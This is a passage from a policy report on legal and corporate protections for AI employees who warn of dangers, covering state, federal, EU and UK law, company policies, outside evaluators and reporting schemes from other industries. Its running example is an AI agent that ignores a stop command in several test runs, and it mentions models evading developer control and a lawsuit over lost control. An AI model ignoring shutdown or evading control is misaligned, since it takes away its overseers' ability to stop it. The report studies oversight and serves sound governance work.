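SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

*California SB 53* (2025) gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a theft of model weights that causes injury or property damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few specialists in catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide which reading is right. A product engineer who happens to discover a danger could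 well fall outside the definition.

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. But the act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

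- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however much damage it does. Hundreds of deaths that occur separately don't count either. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but that can be hard to show for a new technology. The engineer who found four stop-command failures in fifty runs would have to explain how they could lead to more than 50 serious injuries, and couldn't do that from the logs alone.

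Employees can qualify for protection more easily if the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of those duties, and the employee doesn't have to predict casualties. A worried researcher therefore has good reason to read the framework first. If the company skipped a test it had promised there, reporting the skipped test is legally safer than predicting a disaster.

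The researcher in the test case has no such breach to report, but probably counts as a covered employee and is describing a qualifying danger. SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. This list doesn't include outside evaluators or the press. It doesn't mention directors either, but a board presumably has authority over the company's staff.

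SB 53 doesn't protect the researcher for telling METR, so writing to the Attorney General would have been safer. But LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. METR has the expertise to assess the analysis and a working relationship with the company.

The researcher could still win, because the dismissal followed both reports. If the report to the board played any part in the dismissal, the company must prove, as under the US nuclear whistleblower law, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". The company might cite the unauthorised email to METR, or the researcher's manner, as employers did in the court cases.

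Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees. The company has to update each person who reports every month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused in a report. The researcher could have used this channel to reach the board without signing the analysis, but the board might not have seen it for three months, and the training run could be over by then.

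Employees who report anonymously may also be identified. LawAI notes that the act doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who sent a report, which may be easy if only a few people have seen the data. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who reports a sincere hunch and is then identified may therefore have no legal claim if the company retaliates.

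The most useful remedy may be a temporary court order that stops the retaliation while the case continues. The court must consider whether the retaliation is discouraging other covered employees, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Temporary orders matter because AI changes quickly, and a researcher who is reinstated after three years has missed the decisions the warning was about.

LawAI puts the fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A court can also order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. LawAI expects such an employee to receive damages too, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* criticises the act for not explicitly allowing compensation for economic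 harm or distress.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature an anonymised report each year on the warnings it has reviewed from covered employees. The reports should provide the first official evidence of how much AI staff use the law.

### New York and Illinois

Employees in New York and Illinois rely less than Californians do on protections in AI statutes, because their states' general whistleblower laws already cover reports of dangers that break no law. New York's whistleblower law protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that a serious threat to one person can be enough. Illinois protects any employee with a "good faith belief" that an employer's activity poses such a danger. From 1 January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 begin to regulate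 frontier developers, the general laws will also protect employees who report breaches of those statutes.

Both general laws would probably protect the researcher's report to the board. New York's wouldn't protect the report to METR, because it covers only disclosures to supervisors and public bodies. The Illinois law also covers some disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of them. This might include METR, though that would be an unusual use of the clause. But a researcher employed in California can't choose to rely on Illinois law.

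### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, with no minimum company or model size.

The bill protects people who report breaches of federal law involving AI, or security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies would fit the second category well. The bill also covers reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

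Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes the bill as requiring good faith, but its text protects a person who "reasonably believes" that the bill covers the conduct they report. This standard is harder to meet because a sincere belief can be unreasonable. Under the bill, people could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company whom they reasonably believe can address the problem.

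Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" would require a whistleblower to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that a company could cite even a cosmetic response in its defence. This seems somewhat overstated, because a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate should be enough. Timing is a more awkward problem. When the researcher first writes to the board, the directors haven't yet had a chance to respond, so the company could argue that there was no failure yet for the researcher to report. The researcher would have to argue that managers had already failed by planning the run without adequate precautions. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would solve both problems.

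An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The burden of proof would be the same as under SB 53. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

It is unclear whether back pay would include equity. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 in salary and $1 million in shares each year, and is out of work for a year. Double back pay would be $800,000 if only salary counts and $2.8 million if the shares count too. Sayidali and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing OpenAI's exit terms, and they propose a sentence that would explicitly count taking back equity as retaliation.

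The bill would prevent contracts from waiving a whistleblower's rights or forcing a dispute into arbitration first. But that mainly helps people already prepared to fight, because employees who don't know that a confidentiality agreement is unenforceable may still stay silent because of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission treats imposing a silencing agreement as a violation in itself, and one of its cases ended in an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy that rule.

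Another gap concerns staff at evaluators such as METR, who work for the evaluator and not the developer. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) also recommends covering third parties that assess risks. These changes would protect an evaluator who warns the government, but not a researcher at the developer who warns the evaluator, because METR still wouldn't be among the people the bill lets employees report to.

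OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* considers the bill better than SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure, but the bill isn't law. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

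In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress was still negotiating that bill in mid-November. If neither version passes before the new Congress begins in January, a member will have to reintroduce the proposal. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship, but the whistleblower bill's Democratic sponsors could take up the proposal.

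### What federal preemption could remove

Congress could also weaken state protections by overriding state AI laws. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that combined federal whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state laws about model development, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The draft would have let states keep laws of "general applicability", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Section 1102.5 would probably have survived because it applies to every industry. SB 53's protections for reporting dangers that break no law would have been at greater risk because they apply only to frontier developers.

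The same members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That list doesn't include whistleblower protection, but the bill could still weaken protection for employees who report violations. Section 1102.5 protects someone who reports that a company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. If a federal law replaced those rules with weaker ones, some of the same conduct would become legal, and Section 1102.5 would no longer protect people who report it.

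In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stronger laws. That would largely remove the problem, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

Federal officials can also influence state law without preempting it. In February 2026, the White House told the majority leader of Utah's state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI bill whose many provisions included a right for whistleblowers to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the senate.

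### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European Union law also ties protection to lawbreaking, but the EU imposes more legal duties on AI developers. Its Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states had to put into national law by December 2021, protects people who report breaches of certain kinds of EU law. Since 2 August 2026, these have included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive covers contractors, volunteers and shareholders as well as employees. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers this important because both members of a couple often work in the AI industry.

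The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the researcher reasonably believes that the company has failed to do this for the training run, the researcher's report describes a breach of the Act as well as a danger. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without technically breaking them. But the company could reply that the AI Act generally exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. This would be a serious obstacle for the researcher if the company planned to use the model only internally.

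The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets people report suspected breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. But for the tool's first eight months, the directive did not apply to the AI Act, so someone who reported a breach of that act alone couldn't count on protection from retaliation.

The directive covers reports within an organisation, reports to official authorities and, in limited circumstances, public disclosures. METR is not an official authority, and a confidential email to it isn't obviously a public disclosure. Therefore, if the researcher had reasonable grounds to think the danger was imminent, publishing the analysis might be legally safer than sending it privately to METR.

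The United Kingdom has protected workers who report dangers, even lawful ones, since July 1999, when the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 came into force. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that at least one person's health or safety has been, is being or is likely to be endangered. Since 2013, workers have been able to win a claim even if they did not make the disclosure in good faith, though a tribunal can reduce their compensation by up to 25%.

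The word "likely" could still be a problem. In Kraus v Penna (2004), a case about a possible future breach of a legal duty, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. On that reading, a researcher who put the chance of disaster at 10% might not qualify for protection. The researcher could argue that exposing people to a 10% chance of death already endangers them.

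British law may also protect a researcher who reports a concern to METR. If the company has authorised a procedure for raising concerns with METR, a report under that procedure counts as a report to the employer. Without one, the researcher must meet stricter conditions, including a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true and that going to METR was reasonable. Having told the board first would help. A breach of confidentiality owed to someone else, such as a customer, would count against the researcher.

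### The same two reports under each law

The table assumes that the researcher works in the relevant place and that the training run is lawful.

| Law | In force | Report to the board | Report to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | Unprotected, because there is no violation | Unprotected |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Probably protected | Unprotected |
| New York, general law | Present version since January 2022 | Probably protected | Unprotected |
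| Illinois, general law | Present version since January 2025 | Probably protected | Possibly protected |
| Federal bill | Not law | Probably protected, if the company has already failed to respond | Unprotected |
| EU directive | August 2026 for the AI Act | Protected only if the run defeats the purpose of EU rules | Probably unprotected |
| UK law | July 1999 | Protected if the danger is "likely" | Possibly protected |

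None of these laws clearly protects an employee who reports to an evaluator, even one the company has hired to find dangers. Lawmakers could add evaluators to the list of permitted recipients, limited to those the developer has already given access under a confidentiality agreement. The company would keep its trade secrets, and an employee would no longer risk dismissal for telling the evaluator which results to examine.

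### Should the government pay people who report?

The federal bill would compensate people who suffer retaliation, but it would not reward useful reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission does pay such rewards, and by mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold. The average was about $5 million per person, though a few very large awards raise that figure.

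AI researchers who lose their jobs give up high pay and valuable shares, and a successful retaliation claim can at best restore these after a long dispute. An award for reporting could make the risk worthwhile and also encourage reports from people who don't work at the company. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the commission's programme has rewarded outsiders for years, while the AI bills leave out unpaid academics and testers.

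Funding such awards would be difficult. The commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in a successful case, but a lawful training run produces no penalty. Even for a breach of SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, less than a sixth of the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. The government could offer a fixed prize for warnings about lawful dangers, but someone would have to decide which warnings deserved it. That would be hard when a company cancels the run, because nobody could observe whether the model would have escaped.

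The prospect of an award can also make a warning less convincing, because a company could accuse the person giving the warning of exaggerating. Jacob Coxon's willingness to give up Anthropic shares, by contrast, was good evidence of sincerity. An employee might also delay a report so that the violation, and the possible penalty, would grow. The objection that awards tempt people to bypass their employer has weaker support, since about three-quarters of the award winners who were current or former company insiders had raised the matter internally first.

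More reports would also require more people who can assess them. LawAI says that California's Attorney General and its Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, need specialist expertise to evaluate AI risks. Until they have it, awards could attract so many weaker warnings that officials miss a good one.

Whistleblower awards make most sense for concealed incidents and false safety statements, because investigators can check these against documents and punish them with fines. A researcher who objects to a lawful training run would gain more from a law that protected their job and equity.

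## Company policies and procedures for receiving warnings

When no statute protects a warning, the employee who gave it has to rely on the company's own promises. These appear in the contracts employees sign when they join or leave, and in the company's rules for reporting concerns.

### Agreements that buy silence

OpenAI's 2024 exit terms put departing employees' equity at risk unless they promised, with no end date, not to criticise the company. Bullock and Arnold explain that the promise covered even criticism based on public facts, so a former employee could have broken it by agreeing with a critical newspaper article. Even polite technical criticism would have broken it.

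Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, had joined OpenAI hoping it would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, according to VentureBeat. He left after it did not. When the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them. Bullock and Arnold point out that this promise left the law unchanged, so another AI company could still propose similar terms.

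An agreement like this can also make the critics who don't sign look eccentric. If ten people leave a company over safety concerns and nine of them sign, the public hears from only one and may conclude that the other nine saw nothing wrong.

Developers' practices now differ. In summer 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, that it used non-disparagement terms only in specific cases where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other, and that its confidentiality clauses allowed reports to regulators. xAI told the institute that it had no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it was removing them. Meta, by contrast, enforced an arbitration clause that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former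 policy director at Facebook, from promoting her critical book about the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes her on stage in London, sealing her lips and gesturing to her fellow speaker to answer whenever the conversation approached Facebook.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The thirteen AI workers whose June 2024 letter complained about gaps in whistleblower law called it "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

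- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and never to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

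OpenAI has largely accepted the first request, at least formally. The anonymous internal channels that SB 53 requires cover part of the second, but no company is obliged to let staff report anonymously to an independent expert organisation. Tomek Korbak's public criticism of OpenAI while he worked there fits the third request.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, and OpenAI's policy still treats leaks to the media as misconduct. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it before going public, but they did not define "adequate" or "failed". If the board considers an engineer's report and decides to release the agent anyway, the engineer may think the process failed while the directors think it worked. A company could settle part of this in advance, for example by agreeing that 30 days without a reply counts as failure,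 but it would be much harder to agree on what happens when the board replies but makes the wrong decision.

### What the policies cover

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. This followed a second dispute over its contracts, in which insiders said its confidentiality terms seemed to require them to ask permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent them from going to regulators.

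AIWI wants other developers to publish their policies too, and then to publish statistics on how many reports they receive and what happens to those reports. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its policy, and that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had not responded to questions about theirs. One AI company, which AIWI's founder would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

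OpenAI and xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in detail, so their policies can be compared directly. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI declined to answer the part of the survey about these policies.

| Question, summer 2025 | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the policy protect? | Current employees and contractors | Current employees |
| What can they report? | Lawbreaking, breaches of the safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to compromise safety | Lawbreaking, credible safety concerns, pressure to compromise safety, misleading statements to outsiders |
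| Who receives reports? | Board members, compliance, legal, human resources, an outside third party, regulators | Human resources, regulators |
| Can they report anonymously? | Yes, with technical safeguards | No |
| Do investigators need management's approval to start? | No | Yes |
| Can investigators consult AI experts? | Yes, inside the company | No arrangement |
| Is there a deadline for replying? | No | No |
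| Can someone appeal to the board if a deadline passes? | No deadline to miss | No deadline to miss |
| Does the policy protect good-faith or reasonable reports? | Yes | Yes |

According to these answers, an xAI engineer who found that an agent ignored the stop command would have had to sign a report to human resources. Staff there would have needed management's approval to investigate and had no set way to consult an AI expert. Management could have blocked the inquiry without disputing the test results. An OpenAI engineer had far better options, but neither company promised a reply by a set date.

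xAI also left breaches of its own safety framework off its list of concerns, and OpenAI left off misleading statements to outsiders about what its AI can do. An OpenAI employee who thought the company had misled METR would therefore have had to report it as something else, such as a breach of the law.

Some of the answers are out of date. OpenAI expanded its policy in 2026, and SB 53 now sets minimum rules for large developers' reporting channels. The companies were also describing their own policies, so the answers don't show how well either company follows its rules.

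Anthropic made more specific promises in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the official in charge of the policy, and could take reports about that official's conduct to the board. Anthropic also promised that its contracts would not stop anyone from publicly raising safety concerns. But the reporting process covered breaches of the policy, so it was less useful to an employee who thought the policy itself was too weak.

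Google, Meta and Microsoft have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation and give employees ways to report violations, but the codes mainly cover misconduct such as fraud, harassment and conflicts of interest. A warning about a model can end up with no team responsible for it. At Microsoft, for example, the security desk closed Shane Jones's report as somebody else's responsibility. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must also let employees report accounting concerns anonymously to a committee of the board. Anthropic has had that duty since it listed in November 2026, but warnings about dangerous models rarely involve accounting.

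### Good faith and tone

The survey asked about good faith but not about tone or respect. An employer can still consider tone when judging good faith. Good faith ought to mean that the person believes the warning, but a manager who has just read "admit that you care more about the date" may take the insult as proof that the engineer is pursuing a grudge. In the case samples, people with a grudge were sometimes right, so a protection that depends on motive can exclude accurate warnings.

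In its October 2026 statement on the dismissals, reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI promised to "continue to be extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes". This might help, and would presumably cover an engineer who misreads the logs. It is unclear whether it would also protect someone who insults the manager while giving an accurate warning, because rudeness isn't a mistake about safety.

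A policy could require investigators to assess the facts in a report however the sender worded them, and require someone with no stake in the outcome to handle any complaint about the wording after the investigation ends. The company could still discipline an engineer for abuse, but it could no longer use the complaint as a substitute for the investigation.

### When the company's lawyers receive the report

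Transformer notes that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company if a report led to a claim against it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that employees could also go to board members or a third party. But a report sent to either may still reach the lawyers if it suggests that the company has broken the law.

Suppose the engineer tells a company lawyer that the agent ignored the stop command in four runs, and that the sales team has told customers it always stops. The lawyer has to find out what happened, which requires interviews, records and a clear written conclusion. But the lawyer also has to protect the company if a customer sues, and that conclusion could be the most damaging document the company holds. If the company later dismisses the engineer, the legal department will look for reasons to doubt the engineer's account, perhaps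 using what the engineer told the lawyer in confidence. In the United States, the lawyer's client is normally the company, so the company decides whether to keep the conversation secret.

Outside lawsuits make this problem worse. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's Attorney General cited 80 incidents that he said showed the company had lost control of its AI. An OpenAI employee who reports another such incident to the legal department is now giving potential evidence to the people defending the lawsuit.

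Lawyers are still useful because they know which incidents the company must report to regulators and can warn executives that ignoring a report is itself a legal risk. Their conflict of interest is less serious if someone else receives the report first and decides whether to investigate. A board committee could do this with its own outside lawyer, as long as that lawyer doesn't also defend the company. In Kong's case, the complaint that led to the auditor's dismissal came from the bank's head of legal.

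### Talking to external evaluators

On 15 October 2026, two weeks after the dismissals at OpenAI, Anthropic gave its staff clearer rules on talking to evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

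UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. An Anthropic engineer could therefore tell METR about the stop-command failures without asking anyone. But the engineer could not explain the failures if the cause lay in the model's architecture, even though METR may need that explanation. The exception for privileged information could also keep the results of an investigation from METR, because a company might make them privileged by having its lawyers run the investigation.

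OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, are narrower, and their terms differ. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff inside | Six | Six, for four months |
| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share | OpenAI approves employees in advance; Apollo must involve OpenAI if others make contact |
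| Off limits | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The rule on conversations matters most for internal warnings. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which reproduces an NPR report, explains that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An engineer who isn't on the list therefore can't use Apollo to bypass a hostile manager without the company finding out. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

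Interviewing employees helps only if the assessors know whom to ask for. Suppose 100 people work on a model, three of them know about the stop-command failures, and OpenAI approves 20 people for interviews. Even if OpenAI chose the 20 at random, there would be a 51% chance that they included none of the three. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat, where an outsider might notice who was worried.

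Other terms limit what an assessor could do with a warning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will initially study a single large training run. Zvi observes that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An employee who knows that the company skipped a promised test would therefore have no assessor whose job is to look into it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which should at least let readers see what it could not examine.

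There are reasonable arguments for some of these limits. A design that explains why a model is dangerous may also be a valuable trade secret, and Reuters reports that this has been a central difficulty in negotiations between developers and evaluators. OpenAI says no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI control so much of what assessors can see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI and the assessors themselves published the terms the article criticises.

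Mother Jones also explains why conversations with staff are valuable. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had far worse judgement than human researchers. An employee who could point them to the right logs might have saved them days.

METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Employees would also need written permission to start a conversation themselves. Anthropic's guidance comes closer to this than OpenAI's list, but METR is the only evaluator on those terms. Anthropic places evaluators in three tiers, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Employees need to know an evaluator's tier before assuming it can act on what they tell it.

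### Differing Professional Opinions at the nuclear regulator

Other fields have procedures designed to get a hearing for people who disagree with their superiors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has one for its own staff. An employee who disagrees with a decision on technical, legal or policy grounds can file a Differing Professional Opinion. The process works roughly as follows:

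1. The employee tries to settle the matter informally with a supervisor.
2. If that fails, the employee files a form giving the agency's current position, the employee's own view, and what could happen if the agency doesn't accept it.
3. A programme manager checks that the dispute qualifies.
4. A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who were not directly involved in the decision. The employee can propose candidates for one of the places.
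5. The panel agrees on a written summary of the concern with the employee, investigates and makes recommendations.
6. The senior manager decides and explains the decision in writing.
7. The employee can appeal to a more senior official, and can ask the agency to publish the case file.

Much of the tone disappears between the second and fifth steps. The form has no space for an opinion of the manager's character, and the panel works from an agreed summary rather than the email that started the argument. If the engineer with the faulty agent used this process, the panel would read about four failures in fifty runs, whichever of the three messages the engineer had sent.

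The process sometimes changes what the NRC does, but it can be very slow. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, began warning in the early 1990s about cracks in the thin tubes inside steam generators. In 2001 a group from the agency's independent advisory committee on reactor safety agreed that some of his concerns deserved more work, and the NRC added them to its plans. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it met its licence requirements given new information about earthquakes. A panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. Unlike Boisjoly and Rocha, he got a reasoned answer, though that does not mean the answer was right.

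Formal protection hasn't removed the fear of punishment. In 2018, NRC staff studied reprisal and its chilling effect on people who raise differing views, and recorded accounts from employees who believed that speaking up had harmed them. These accounts show that a form and an independent panel are not enough to make employees feel safe. They don't establish how often retaliation happened, because people who lose a dispute may blame retaliation for a disappointing career. The form includes the employee's name, and the supervisor who lost the argument may still write that employee's next appraisal.

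An AI developer could copy the panel but would need it to work much faster. A review that takes several months would come too late for a release planned for that week, unless the company delayed the release. One option is a two-day review by three people outside the product team, with the release automatically delayed until they report. The delay would cost money, so the company would have to limit it to serious concerns, perhaps by requiring a second employee to agree that the concern deserves a review.

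### Confidential reporting in aviation

The American system of confidential aviation reporting grew out of a warning that reached too few people. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

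The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting reports in 1976. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic now sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may phone the reporter for details. They then return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who can keep it as proof of filing. They remove names and other identifying details from the rest. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or another organisation that can fix it. The anonymised report can go into a public database.

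The FAA will generally waive the penalty for someone who broke a rule unintentionally if they file a report within ten days and have not committed another violation in the past five years. The waiver doesn't apply to crimes or accidents, so people can't use it to excuse deliberate recklessness.

NASA has received more than two million reports through the system and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It is hard to show how many accidents the reports have prevented, because NASA can send an alert but can't order anyone to act on it, and flying has become safer for many other reasons. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about one hazard may mean only that more people have started reporting it.

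The FAA's waiver doesn't bind a pilot's employer. Many airlines therefore run programmes of their own, in which representatives of the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA review each report together. These programmes depend on trust, and the one for pilots at American Airlines lapsed in 2008 after the company and the union failed to agree on how far it should shield pilots from discipline.

For AI, the most useful feature may be that NASA can pass a warning from one company to its competitors. If Anthropic's agents sometimes ignore a stop command, OpenAI's might too, and an engineer at one company has no safe way to tell the other. Separating a report from the person who wrote it also removes most of the personal conflict. For example, analysts can rewrite "anyone competent would have caught this" as a description of the missing test.

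Anonymity would be much harder to preserve, though. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, but perhaps only five engineers have tested a particular agent's stop command. Analysts could describe the fault in general terms or hold reports until several similar ones arrive. Either method makes the warning less useful to the people fixing the fault, and waiting is especially harmful when the danger is imminent.

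### The two-challenge rule

Some warnings require action within seconds. Airlines developed the two-challenge rule for when a pilot is making a dangerous mistake or has become incapacitated without anyone noticing. If the pilot at the controls doesn't respond properly to two challenges, the other pilot takes over.

Hospitals have adapted the rule. In TeamSTEPPS, a training programme developed by US government agencies, a nurse or junior doctor who sees a danger says so. If the senior doctor ignores the warning, the junior person repeats it, perhaps in different words, and the senior doctor is supposed to acknowledge it. If the answer is still unsatisfactory, the junior person takes stronger action, such as calling a supervisor or stopping the procedure. The programme also teaches a short script in which the speaker says first that they are concerned, then that they are uncomfortable, and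 finally that this is a safety issue.

When a hospital teaches all its staff the same script for warnings, a surgeon who hears "this is a safety issue" has less reason to take the nurse's bluntness as insolence. The phrase also has an agreed level of seriousness, so the surgeon can judge how serious the warning is without knowing whether the nurse is usually calm or dramatic. The phrase will lose that advantage if staff start using it for minor matters.

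Repetition helps most when the listener is distracted. If a busy surgeon misses 40% of challenges, and each miss is independent, the chance of missing two in a row is 16%. But a surgeon who heard the first challenge and disagreed with it will probably disagree with the second. In that case, the rule depends on its third step, in which somebody else can intervene.

The evidence that training makes people more likely to speak up is mixed. In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (2009), Pian-Smith and colleagues put 40 trainee anaesthetists through simulated operations in which senior staff made questionable decisions. After a discussion that taught them the rule, the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Raemer and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Improving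 Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016). They randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulation, and found no significant difference between the groups. Participants said they had held back because they were unsure about the problem and feared repercussions, and learning a script doesn't remove those obstacles.

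Hospital staff also still worry about blame. In a large survey that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published in 2018, only 47% of answers about whether hospitals respond to mistakes without punishment were positive, among the lowest scores for any topic. The questions covered people's own mistakes, not challenges to a superior, but a nurse who expects to be punished for an error may well expect to be punished for interrupting too.

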